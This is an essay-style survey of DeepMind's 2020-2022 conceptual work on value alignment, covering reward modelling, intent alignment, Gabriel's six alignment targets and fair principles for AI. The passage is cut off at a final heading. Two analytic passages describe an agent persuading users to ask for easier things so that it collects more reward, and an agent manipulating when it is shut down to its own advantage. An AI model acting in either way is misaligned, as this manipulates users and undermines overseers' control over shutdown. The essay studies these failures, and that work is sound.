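# DeepMind's conceptual work on value alignment for language agents, 2020 to 2022

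## What alignment meant in 2020 and who was writing about it at DeepMind

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave in line with human values. Between 2020 and 2022, philosophers, ethicists and safety researchers published a few papers on the subject at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and that has been called Google DeepMind since 2023. The papers discussed whose values a system should follow, how a system that only produces text can still go wrong, and what counts as good conversation with a machine.

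Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divided value alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values or principles to build in. Gabriel began by disputing what he called the "simple thesis", the view that engineers can solve the technical part first and load in whatever values they like later.

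### Reinforcement learning, reward models and language models

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far) so that it collects as much reward as possible in the long run. The reward defines which outcomes count as good or bad, so if it leaves out something the designers wanted, training gives the agent no incentive to provide it.

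This can go wrong even in a game with a score. Gabriel's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which an agent learned to maximise its points by looping in circles and never finished the race. The points were only a proxy for what the designers wanted.

Most useful tasks don't come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, gave the examples of answering emails, software engineering and running a business. It proposed learning the reward from people. A person gives feedback on samples of the agent's behaviour, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's predictions, as it would on the score in a game. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the person can keep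 correcting the reward model as the agent develops new behaviour.

The feedback often takes the form of comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to give either one a mark out of ten. The reward model assigns each attempt a score, r(A) and r(B), and treats the probability that the person prefers A as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The resulting model can rate millions of attempts in place of a human judge.

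Leike and colleagues saw a practical gain in this, because reinforcement learning agents could need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, more than anyone could rate in full. The person also needs only to recognise a good outcome, without knowing how to achieve it. But the approach rests on two assumptions stated in the paper: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper also says that success is not guaranteed.

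A language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, written p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) for word number t. Training on an enormous quantity of text from the web raises the probability of the word that actually came next. To generate text, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

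That objective does not reward a model for being truthful or serving anyone's interests. A model that has learned to continue web text well will continue a false claim in the same style. Developers therefore use a reward model, which learns from people's ratings of the language model's outputs, either to pick the best of several outputs or to train the language model further. Researchers had tried this method mainly on games, but it also suited text.

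### The problem as researchers posed it before 2020

Leike and colleagues put the "agent alignment problem" as a question about users: how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They then set aside what they called the "preference payload". Whose preferences should the agent follow? How should it trade off the preferences of different people? When should it disobey? The paper grants that these questions have "obvious importance" and leaves them out of scope, restricting itself to one agent and one user. Its justification is that reward modelling is agnostic about ethics, law and the user's preferences, so long as people supply enough feedback. (It does allow that the payload might change how much feedback is enough.)

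That was a sensible way to make a research problem tractable, but it also meant that a solution could fully meet the paper's own standard and still serve a user with terrible intentions.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, had proposed a narrower target in 2018, now usually called intent alignment. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he explained that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. In one of his examples, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken about the person's tastes but still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the person wanted. More knowledge or skill would make the assistant better at its job without making it more aligned.

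The narrow definition is attractive because it picks out what may be the most dangerous kind of failure. A system that is trying to help and gets things wrong will do harm by mistake, whereas a capable system working against its operator could do harm systematically. But the definition leaves out questions about which wants are good and whose wants count. Christiano explicitly acknowledged this and regarded them as separate problems. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the online discussion of alignment, objected that the division made some urgent problems look secondary, including helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation.

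When Kenton, Everitt and colleagues reviewed the existing surveys of AI safety in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), they found that nearly all of them assumed a "delegate agent", one that acts in the world on a person's behalf. Almost nobody had worked through what misalignment would look like in an ordinary text generator. In a widely read 2016 survey, Dario Amodei and others used a cleaning robot as their example and held that speech and recommendation systems had relatively little potential to cause harm. A 2017 set of test problems placed its agents in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares, and a 2018 overview drew on gridworlds and video games. Older work on "Oracle AI" did consider a system that only answers questions, but it assumed a machine at least as intelligent as a person.

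Much of this discussion took place outside academic journals. LessWrong is a public web forum where people have long discussed reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. On 29 October 2018, its team launched a more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum. Every post there also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and Forum members can promote good LessWrong posts to the Forum (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). By its third anniversary in 2021, the Forum held about two thousand posts, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Only some 50 to 100 people, from DeepMind, OpenAI, a few research institutes and their circles of collaborators, could post without review.

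The FAQ also reports a survey of 34 early users, who said how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. Theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 out of 5, and machine-learning research of the kind done by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind scored 4.2. None of the eight categories mentioned ethics or political philosophy. The survey is thin evidence of what the users cared about, but its categories give a fair idea of what the organisers expected alignment research to include.

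### The authors

Iason Gabriel came to alignment from political philosophy, and TIME's *Iason Gabriel* (2024) called a political theorist "a rare sight at a big tech company". He took a doctorate in political theory at Oxford, taught there as a fellow of St John's College, and spent several years working for the United Nations in post-conflict areas. He joined DeepMind in August 2017, according to the me.sh profile page *Iason Gabriel*, and worked in its Ethics Research Team.

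In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Gabriel said he wanted to show machine-learning researchers that the choice of values raised questions worth their attention, and to show moral and political philosophers that AI was worth theirs. His preparation of the 2020 paper fits that aim. In DeepMind's summary of it, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he thanked more than fifty people for comments, including audiences at Stanford, Princeton, Warwick and Berkeley, and a journal published the full version. He still works at DeepMind, where he leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the 2026–27 programme of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*.

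Zachary Kenton and Geoffrey Irving came from the safety side. Kenton wrote a doctorate in theoretical physics, on string theory and cosmology, before moving into machine learning. OATML's *Zac Kenton*, a page from his former research group at Oxford, lists a spell at the university's Future of Humanity Institute and a postdoctoral post in 2018 and 2019, with work on robustness and safe exploration in reinforcement learning. From there he went to DeepMind's AGI safety team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human breadth of ability.)

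Irving had worked at OpenAI with Christiano and Amodei on ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The best known of these is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. By 2022 he led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, which was working towards debate with real language models.

Laura Weidinger worked on ethics at DeepMind and wrote with both camps. William Isaac, a social scientist with a background in political science, was also on the ethics side. Shakir Mohamed is harder to place because he trained as a machine-learning researcher and later turned to the politics of the field. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, was at the University of Edinburgh when she and Gabriel wrote their 2022 paper on conversation.

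The two groups worked together. Kenton, Irving and Tom Everitt (who had also co-written the 2018 reward modelling agenda) wrote the 2021 paper on language agents with Gabriel and Weidinger. But the groups differed over what the central problem was, and their choice of topics reflects this.

### GPT-3 and the turn to text

Gabriel's 2020 paper discusses advanced AI in terms of reinforcement learning, which he called a particularly promising approach to building more advanced systems. Language models play almost no part in the argument. Fourteen months later, the paper by Kenton and colleagues focused on them.

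In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. It was surprisingly general. A user could put a few examples of a task into the prompt, such as sentences with their translations, and the model would often continue correctly without further training. Kenton and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of next-word prediction, arguing that a model must learn a great deal about what words describe to predict them well across the whole web.

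This changed the practical case for studying text. Kenton and colleagues reasoned that capable language systems might arrive earlier than people had thought, and that companies can deploy digital products faster than physical ones. People could already try a system that answered questions in fluent English, while robots that could run a household existed only in thought experiments. People could no longer simply assume that a text-only system could do little serious harm, and Kenton and colleagues set out to challenge that idea.

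GPT-3 was only part of the reason for the shift. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving gave another reason, which dates from his time at OpenAI. He argued that getting machines to do what people want requires asking people what they want and discussing the hard cases, which people do in language. He had reached the limits of thought experiments and toy mathematical models and needed to try his supervision methods on real conversations. He also argued that alignment work on any task will need language plus whatever the task involves, so choosing language as the task leaves less to build. Irving therefore saw language models as a tool for alignment research as well as a source of risk.

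### The papers in order of date

The list runs past 2022 because the experiments and later restatements did.

- **January 2020:** Gabriel, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, on what AI should align with and how to choose fairly (journal publication in October 2020).
- **July 2020:** Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and Isaac, *Decolonial AI*, on AI and the legacy of colonial power.
- **March 2021:** Kenton and colleagues, *Alignment of Language Agents*, on how designers' mistakes lead text-producing systems astray.
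- **December 2021:** Weidinger and colleagues, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of harms.
- **Spring 2022:** Gabriel, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.
- **September 2022:** Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, on norms of good conversation for language models (journal version 2023).
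- **November 2022:** Michiel Bakker and colleagues, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, on machine-written consensus statements.
- **April 2023:** Weidinger and colleagues, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, a set of experiments on how people choose principles for AI.
- **April 2024:** Gabriel and colleagues, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report of 274 pages on systems that act for their users.
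- **October 2024:** Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a larger test of machine-written group statements.

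## Whether the choice of values can wait, and six things AI could be aligned with (January 2020)

If the simple thesis is true, engineers can leave the choice of values until last. Gabriel doubted the thesis for two reasons. The methods engineers use may suit some moral theories better than others. And even when a system learns values from people, so that nobody has to write them down, someone still has to decide which people it learns from.

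### Reward and moral theory

A reinforcement learning agent looks for the actions that will bring the most reward over time. Act utilitarianism also involves maximising a quantity, since it holds that the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. Gabriel therefore expected utilitarianism and related moral theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, to be the easiest to build into such an agent.

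Other theories fit less well. Someone might want AI to treat people with enough respect, but without so much deference that other values suffer. That calls for "satisficing", which means stopping at a sufficient level, and a maximiser has no reason to stop. (Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a partial fix called a quantilizer, which is indifferent between the options in a top tier and so doesn't hunt for the very best one.)

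Rights are harder still, because a right rules out certain treatment of a person even when that treatment would do more good overall. Penalising a reward maximiser for violations doesn't make it treat rights as prohibitions, because it will still commit a violation when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 points whenever it is caught lying to a user. Even if every lie is caught, it will lie to gain 1,200 points. If only one lie in a hundred is caught, the expected penalty is 10 points, so it will lie to gain 50. Engineers can impose a separate constraint on the agent instead, but Gabriel noted that they must then specify it completely in advance, and that trained agents tend to respect it only approximately. Kantian and contractualist theories are even harder to implement, since an agent that follows them has to understand what a reason is and put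 reasons to hypothetical tests, which most agents in 2020 were nowhere near being able to do.

This argument is limited because a reward can depend on everything an agent has done so far, so in principle a reward function can express almost any moral view, including one that forbids breaking promises. The difficulty lies in what training will reliably produce, and that can change as methods change. Gabriel wrote only that it "seems possible" that methods influence which values people can encode. He concluded more boldly that there is no way to set normative questions aside altogether, which the resemblance between reward and utilitarianism can't support by itself. He did keep one part of the simple thesis as a design aim, that AI should be compatible with many different values, but engineers would have to work to achieve this.

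### Learning values from people

His other argument is harder to rebut. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent uses examples of behaviour to infer the reward they seem to maximise. An agent might learn good conduct this way by imitating a moral expert, or infer values from records of many people. Engineers might also run many agents through a simulated society and keep the ones that behave most morally.

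But before training starts, the designer has to make moral judgments about who counts as a moral expert, whether the records should include the behaviour of sociopaths and fanatics, and what makes one simulated agent more moral than another.

Gabriel traced the problem to the distinction between facts and values. Nobody can work out what people ought to do solely from what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. If a company trains a hiring system on the decisions of managers who favoured men, a system that learns perfectly will favour men too, and more data will only make it match the managers' bias more closely. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example from the theory of choice. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A system that matched these preferences exactly would reproduce the inconsistency and fail to serve the person's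 actual interests.

### The case for waiting

The best defence of the simple thesis is that values matter, but choosing them can come after the technical work. Under Paul Christiano's intent alignment, a system should try to do what its operator wants, which requires no theory of the good. People will give AI systems particular jobs, such as investing a sum of money without too much risk, and later much larger ones. Engineers need a general method for getting a system to do a job as people meant it. Markets, regulation and public pressure can then settle which jobs to hand over, as they do for other technologies.

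This plan also tolerates mistakes better. A system that does a bounded job with ordinary common sense can get some moral questions wrong without catastrophe, whereas a powerful system that maximises some definition of the good needs a nearly perfect definition, because it will exploit whatever the definition leaves out.

Waiting also avoids a premature commitment. One forum user, who posted a link to Gabriel's paper after skimming it, suspected that it chose a way to aggregate preferences more specifically than was safe. One commenter on *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a forum post by a user called MichaelA, expected most of the difficulty to lie in specifying or finding values at all, and thought it premature to worry about combining them. Another compared doing so to buying a pizza cutter, which is a waste of money if the pizza doesn't arrive.

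Gabriel could accept much of this, because he distinguished two levels of ambition. Minimalist value alignment ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. Maximalist value alignment aims for the correct or best scheme, for a whole society or the whole world. He agreed with the minimalists' starting point, that optimising for almost any single metric could end badly. But a system could be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what is best. Someone could therefore work on the minimalist version now and leave the maximalist one for later without contradiction.

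Even the minimalist version involves some choices, though. To do a job as people meant it, a system has to account for what they take for granted, and some of that is moral. An assistant asked to raise money quickly should rule out robbery. Defenders of waiting can fairly reply that children pick up this kind of common sense without any moral theory, so a machine might too.

They have a weaker answer to the question of power. A system that does what its operator wants puts the operator's values into effect and does nothing for the people the operator's projects harm. That matters little while the system stays in the laboratory. Once a company releases it, the company has to decide what the system will refuse to do, and the choice of values can't wait.

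### How freely developers have been able to load values

Since 2020, developers have trained language models with methods that test the simple thesis in practice. One is training with a reward model, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judge outputs by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Another is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the revisions.

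Neither method depends on a particular set of values. A developer can change the values by asking the raters different questions or rewriting the document. Collective Constitutional AI, one of the approaches that *Positive Alignment* (2026) reviews, takes its principles from public deliberation.

*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's values after training. A short prompt gives the model a role, such as mother or judge, and a few critics with their own roles accept or revise its draft answer. The paper includes a proof that, in an idealised case, a role works better than any fixed list of principles because it conveys both values and how to apply them. "Judge", for instance, implies fairness and deciding by evidence and law. In the experiments, concrete roles such as "mother" worked better than abstract ones such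 as "parent", and most of the benefit came in the first three rounds of revision, especially the first.

That is fairly good evidence for the simple thesis, since the values were added last. But all the roles came from a "guardianship" repertoire, so the experiments don't show whether a prompt could give the model an ethic that conflicts with what it had already absorbed. If a role and a list of principles have different effects, then the form in which values are given to the model influences what it does, which is close to what Gabriel suspected.

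Feedback training also brings in values that nobody deliberately chose. Raters disagree, and developers pool their comparisons into one reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Developers therefore adopt a voting rule even if they never thought about how to weigh one person against another. *Position* (2026), citing Gabriel, similarly objects that treating disagreement as noise to average away "smuggles in" an answer to whose values count.

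Leading language models are far more homogeneous than human populations, according to *Positive Alignment*. A further limit, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), is that developers fix the training signal when they collect the ratings, so a deployed model keeps following the preferences recorded then while its users change.

The simple thesis looks about half right. Developers can swap one set of stated principles for another more easily than the 2020 argument gave reason to expect, and today's models can at least discuss rights and reasons. But the training process settles some questions of value before developers apply any stated principles.

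### Six targets

Even a designer with a perfect loading method needs to know what to load. Gabriel noticed that people described the goal of alignment in similar terms that meant different things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles referred to human values, and the reward modelling agenda of 2018 referred to the user's intentions. (*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that alignment work still often leaves its normative concept unspecified, or conflates it with the behaviour that developers want.) Gabriel separated six possible targets, mainly for the case of one person and one agent.

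**Instructions.** The agent does what the person tells it to do. This keeps the person in charge, but it fails when the agent takes instructions too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. The boat-racing agent in CoastRunners is a modern example. People can rarely state an objective that covers everything they care about, and optimizing even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous.

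**Expressed intentions.** The agent does what the person means. It would know without being told that it must not destroy property or hurt anyone while running an errand. For this, it may need to thoroughly understand language and the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Gabriel thought researchers were right to work hard on the gap between what people say and what they mean. But people can intend something irrational, misinformed or cruel, and an agent that understands them perfectly will still do it. Systems that work much faster than people will also face decisions about which nobody has formed an intention.

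An agent aligned with **revealed preferences** does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer. The agent can observe this behaviour and respond in real time without waiting for orders, and economists have long studied how to infer preferences from behaviour.

The technical trouble is what Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy: for any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. The crudest is a reward of zero everywhere, under which whatever a person does is optimal. Assumptions about human rationality narrow the set, but those assumptions are themselves controversial. A common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that a person chooses option c

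P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility for the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that reward models use for comparisons.) Now reverse both signs. A person with utility −U and β = −1 makes every choice with the same probability as a person with utility U and β = 1, because the minus signs cancel. One of them usually gets what they want, and the other perversely pursues what they hate. No record of choices, however long, can tell them apart. An observer has to assume that people mostly go after what they want, and that assumption can't come from the record.

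Even if the agent solved this problem, Gabriel saw no reason why revealed preferences should have authority. People prefer things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others live, including others' sexuality, and some simply want other people to suffer. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation, so an agent that satisfied their preferences would help keep them deprived. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that measuring satisfied preferences can't show whether a system respects people's agency or changes what they want until it is easy to supply.

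**Informed preferences.** The agent does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. This removes many errors, but the agent then needs a standard for correcting the preferences it observes. It also doesn't rule out preferences for cruelty or self-harm. On David Hume's view, someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal. Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that rationality also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting your life to counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which goals it rules out, and Gabriel preferred a target that depended less on that dispute.

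**Interests.** The agent does what is objectively best for the person, so it would not help people harm themselves. People disagree about well-being too, but Gabriel judged this disagreement fairly narrow, because most accept that well-being includes health, security, education, relationships and some autonomy. However, an act can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. Theft might benefit the thief. Punishing an innocent person might avert a riot, but it would still be wrong for a society, or its AI, to do it. This target also does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether future people and animals count.

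**Values.** The agent acts as morality requires, and a person or a society decides what morality requires. This is the target Gabriel favoured.

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a nurse tells an assistant with access to the hospital rota, "Get me as many extra shifts as you can this month." She wants the money. She has taken night shifts in the past because senior colleagues claimed the day shifts first. She doesn't know that earning above a certain amount would end her childcare support. The rota lists a few well-paid day shifts as open, but the ward has promised them to a colleague.

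| Target | What the assistant books |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Every open shift, including some that leave her no time to sleep |
| Expressed intentions | As many shifts as she could actually work |
| Revealed preferences | Mostly nights, because her record shows that she takes them |
| Informed preferences | Enough shifts to stay just below the childcare limit |
| Interests | A few well-paid day shifts with rest between them, including the promised ones |
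| Values | A few shifts with rest between them, leaving the promised ones to the colleague |

Her record of night shifts mostly shows which shifts other people left for her. The last two answers differ only in whether they count the colleague's claim, which isn't part of what is good for the nurse. Both are better for her than the literal answer, but an assistant that books four shifts when she asked for as many as possible has overruled her, and she might reasonably resent it.

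### Principles, and beliefs about value

That tension is a good reason to want principles, as Gabriel did. A principle can state when the agent should follow a person's wishes and when something else takes priority. He pointed to John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm others. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics similarly rank obedience to human orders below a ban on harming people. Under a principle like Mill's, the assistant would book the shifts the nurse intended, warn her about the childcare limit and leave the promised shifts alone. Principles can also cover justice between people, and things that may not be reflected in anyone's wishes or interests, such as the intrinsic value of the natural world.

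Philosophers disagree about whether objective moral values exist, but Gabriel argued that designers needn't settle the matter, because in practice they can only align AI with some set of beliefs about value. If objective values exist, people's beliefs may track them. If they don't, shared moral beliefs still help communities cooperate and settle conflicts, which is a reason for AI to respect those beliefs.

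This is in tension with his earlier argument that nobody can infer what is right from what people already believe. If a society's beliefs define the target, a society with terrible beliefs gets terrible AI. Gabriel warned against tying AI too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. The two arguments are compatible only if some beliefs qualify as a target and others don't. It therefore matters a great deal how people choose the principles and who gets to choose, and he took up both questions in the rest of the paper.

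### Preferences or roles

Gabriel discussed the two preference-based targets in a few pages, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued against them at full length. They describe a "preferentist" approach that combines four claims: people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

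Their main objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, and do so differently in different settings. Some values also can't be measured on a common scale. For example, someone may be unable to decide between a career in music and one in law. If the two were exactly equal in value, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would decide it, but often it doesn't. A single utility number for each option can't represent this kind of indecision.

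A natural repair is to give an AI system a different reward in each context, so that R(s, c) depends on both the situation s and the context c, such as the user's current instruction. But a general assistant that stays in use from one context to the next, and cares about its total reward, will maximise

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

It then gains by moving into contexts where reward is easy to get, for instance by persuading the user to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between sequences of contexts, though they say it remains unclear how to do this at scale.

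The suggestion also has a problem in principle when the change of context is a shutdown, because an agent with no preference about being shut down can still benefit from controlling when it happens. Suppose such an agent shuts itself down at random half the time, and starts in a lucky position in 90% of runs and an unlucky one in 10%. It ends up running and lucky in 45% of cases, running and unlucky in 5%, and off in 50%. If it can commit to a plan beforehand, it does better by shutting down whenever it is unlucky and in 44.4% of the lucky cases. It is still off half the time, but it is now lucky whenever it runs.

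Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still align bounded tools, such as ones that plan trips or buy groceries, with preferences. People using these tools are usually happy to trade cost against comfort on one scale, so a learned reward works well enough. For a general assistant, they propose alignment with the norms of its social role. They found Gabriel's moral target too abstract to put into practice, while most people have some idea of what a good assistant does. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, respects the values behind a request, and refuses to harm others. The nurse's assistant would tell her about the childcare limit and the risk of exhaustion, then let her decide, but it would not take her colleague's shifts.

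They also argue that developers are already doing this under another name. A rater who compares two answers for helpfulness usually isn't the user and has no personal wish for either answer. The rater judges whether each one is good of its kind. On this reading, the ratings are evidence about a standard, which the model learns. This describes the raters' work better than the usual talk of "human preferences", but that talk persists. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still finds developers substituting preferences for values and treating those preferences as homogeneous and static.

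For groups, the standard argument for adding up preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real people don't satisfy the axioms, and that no developer who could realistically build such an impartial planner has an incentive to. They would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated.

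*Position* also rejects aggregated preferences as a target, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, but it would align AI with people's aspirations rather than with roles. *Positive Alignment* gives role standards priority over preferences only in some circumstances. A practical objection to using roles is that designing norms for roles that have never existed requires better social science than anyone now has, whereas utility theory at least offers well-understood mathematics.

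Roles also raise the question that Gabriel raised about inverse reinforcement learning, because somebody has to decide what a good assistant does. Inherited ideas about a role can be unjust. For centuries, people thought a good servant was one who never objected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that norms can be oppressive and that society would have to decide collectively on the norms for an assistant.

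## Fair principles in place of a true morality (2020)

Mill's Harm Principle can tell an assistant when to follow a person's wishes and when to refuse, but plenty of thoughtful people would choose a different principle. It is tempting to wait until moral philosophers find the correct theory and then build that into machines. Gabriel argued that this would be a mistake even if the philosophers succeeded. His argument has four steps:

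1. No moral theory that anyone can now point to is likely to capture the whole truth about morality.
2. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone.
3. Building that theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who disagree with it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.
4. So the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI among people who go on disagreeing about morality.

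Gabriel supported the claim about existing theories by noting that the main Western ones either have strongly counterintuitive implications in some situations or leave too much undecided. The claim about persuasion comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of "the fact of reasonable pluralism". He meant that people who think freely and carefully still reach different conclusions about how to live. More discussion won't reliably end this disagreement, though force might suppress it.

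Some proposals respond to this problem by accepting uncertainty: a person assigns a probability to each moral theory and weighs each option by what the theories imply about it. Suppose a medical assistant could spare a patient distress by lying, and the lie has a value of +10 under one theory and −20 under another. Someone who is 70% confident in the first theory gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 and approves of the lie. Someone who is 60% confident in it gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and disapproves. Both have followed the method correctly, and neither has given the other a reason to change their probabilities. Gabriel noted in a footnote that people who use the method still have to justify their conclusions to others with different, equally reasonable degrees of confidence.

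The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that it is wrong to impose even a true theory on people who reasonably reject it. Otherwise, someone could accept that dissenters will remain and overrule them. Adding this premise makes the claim about the faults of existing theories unnecessary, because the argument then works even if someone has found the true theory.

Gabriel concluded that the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical", a phrase he took from Rawls. Political theorists had long faced a similar problem with the state, since people with different religions and philosophies have to live under one set of laws. These people can keep their beliefs as long as they agree on principles for the matters that the laws cover. Gabriel wanted to use the theorists' methods for AI. He thought a good process would give no party an arbitrary advantage and would include everyone willing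 to cooperate. It would produce detailed guidance with few gaps, which people would continue to support. It would also have to cope with the possibility that most people are wrong about something important.

### Agreement on human rights

One way to find shared principles is to look at what people already accept. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people accept the same principles for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist can both support freedom of worship, the Catholic because faith must be freely chosen and the atheist because the state should not promote religion.

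The most modest version would align each system with the principles of justice of the society that uses it. In the United States, for example, critics have objected that algorithms that recommend parole depart from ideas of fairness on which the criminal justice system rests. But Gabriel thought this approach had limits. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. Decent groups also come into conflict because they have different ideas of what is right, which the psychologist Joshua Greene calls the tragedy of common sense morality. And AI may be hard to divide by country, just as the internet's basic protocols still matter everywhere despite governments' attempts to localise it.

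Gabriel therefore looked for a global consensus, and his main candidate was human rights. Most people agree in practice that everyone, wherever they live, deserves some protection from physical violence. They may also agree that people are entitled to food, shelter, health care and education, and international law already recognises rights to these. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have worked well at reducing harm. Scholars have found justifications for these rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel explained the underlying idea more simply in a Future of Life Institute interview in September 2020. It is a fact that people are fragile and have certain needs, and combined with the value claim that they have moral standing, this gives them a right to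 have those needs met.

The principles with the broadest agreement tend to be the least useful for deciding what a system should try to achieve. Negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support, but they only require others to refrain from doing something. A system that divides a fixed hospital budget between wards could avoid violating anyone's negative rights and still have no basis for choosing between more dialysis and more midwives. A positive right to health care would give it a goal, but positive rights have much less support around the world, partly because somebody has to pay for them.

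Another difficulty is that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a machine or the company that makes it. The philosopher Henry Shue describes human rights as social guarantees against "standard threats", which can change over time. If digital technology creates new threats, people may be owed protections that they have never needed to claim against a government. Gabriel left the details to later work.

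He also considered a consensus that seemed to be forming within AI ethics. In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues analysed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. They found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. But they also found that the documents differed substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

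An overlapping consensus allows people to support a principle for different reasons, but they must still agree on what it requires. One person may think a lending system is fair if it assesses applicants without harmful bias, while another also considers who ends up richer. Both can sign a document in favour of fairness and then demand different systems. This is close to the opposite of what Rawls had in mind, because they share a word but disagree about the principle. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt warned against celebrating agreement on principles too vague to guide anyone's actions.

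The survey also found that companies and other private bodies had produced the largest share of the documents, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Critics of AI's colonial inheritance would soon press this point much harder. Gabriel said in both the paper and the interview that it was premature to claim a meaningful global consensus. The 84 documents are weak evidence of one. Human rights law is considerably better evidence, if only because many governments with little else in common have signed up to it.

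Where people don't yet agree, we can ask what they would agree on if nobody could favour themselves. Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggested that such people would want AI to be safe and probably open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. He expected the principles to vary with the kind of AI.

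### Adding up rankings and voting on principles

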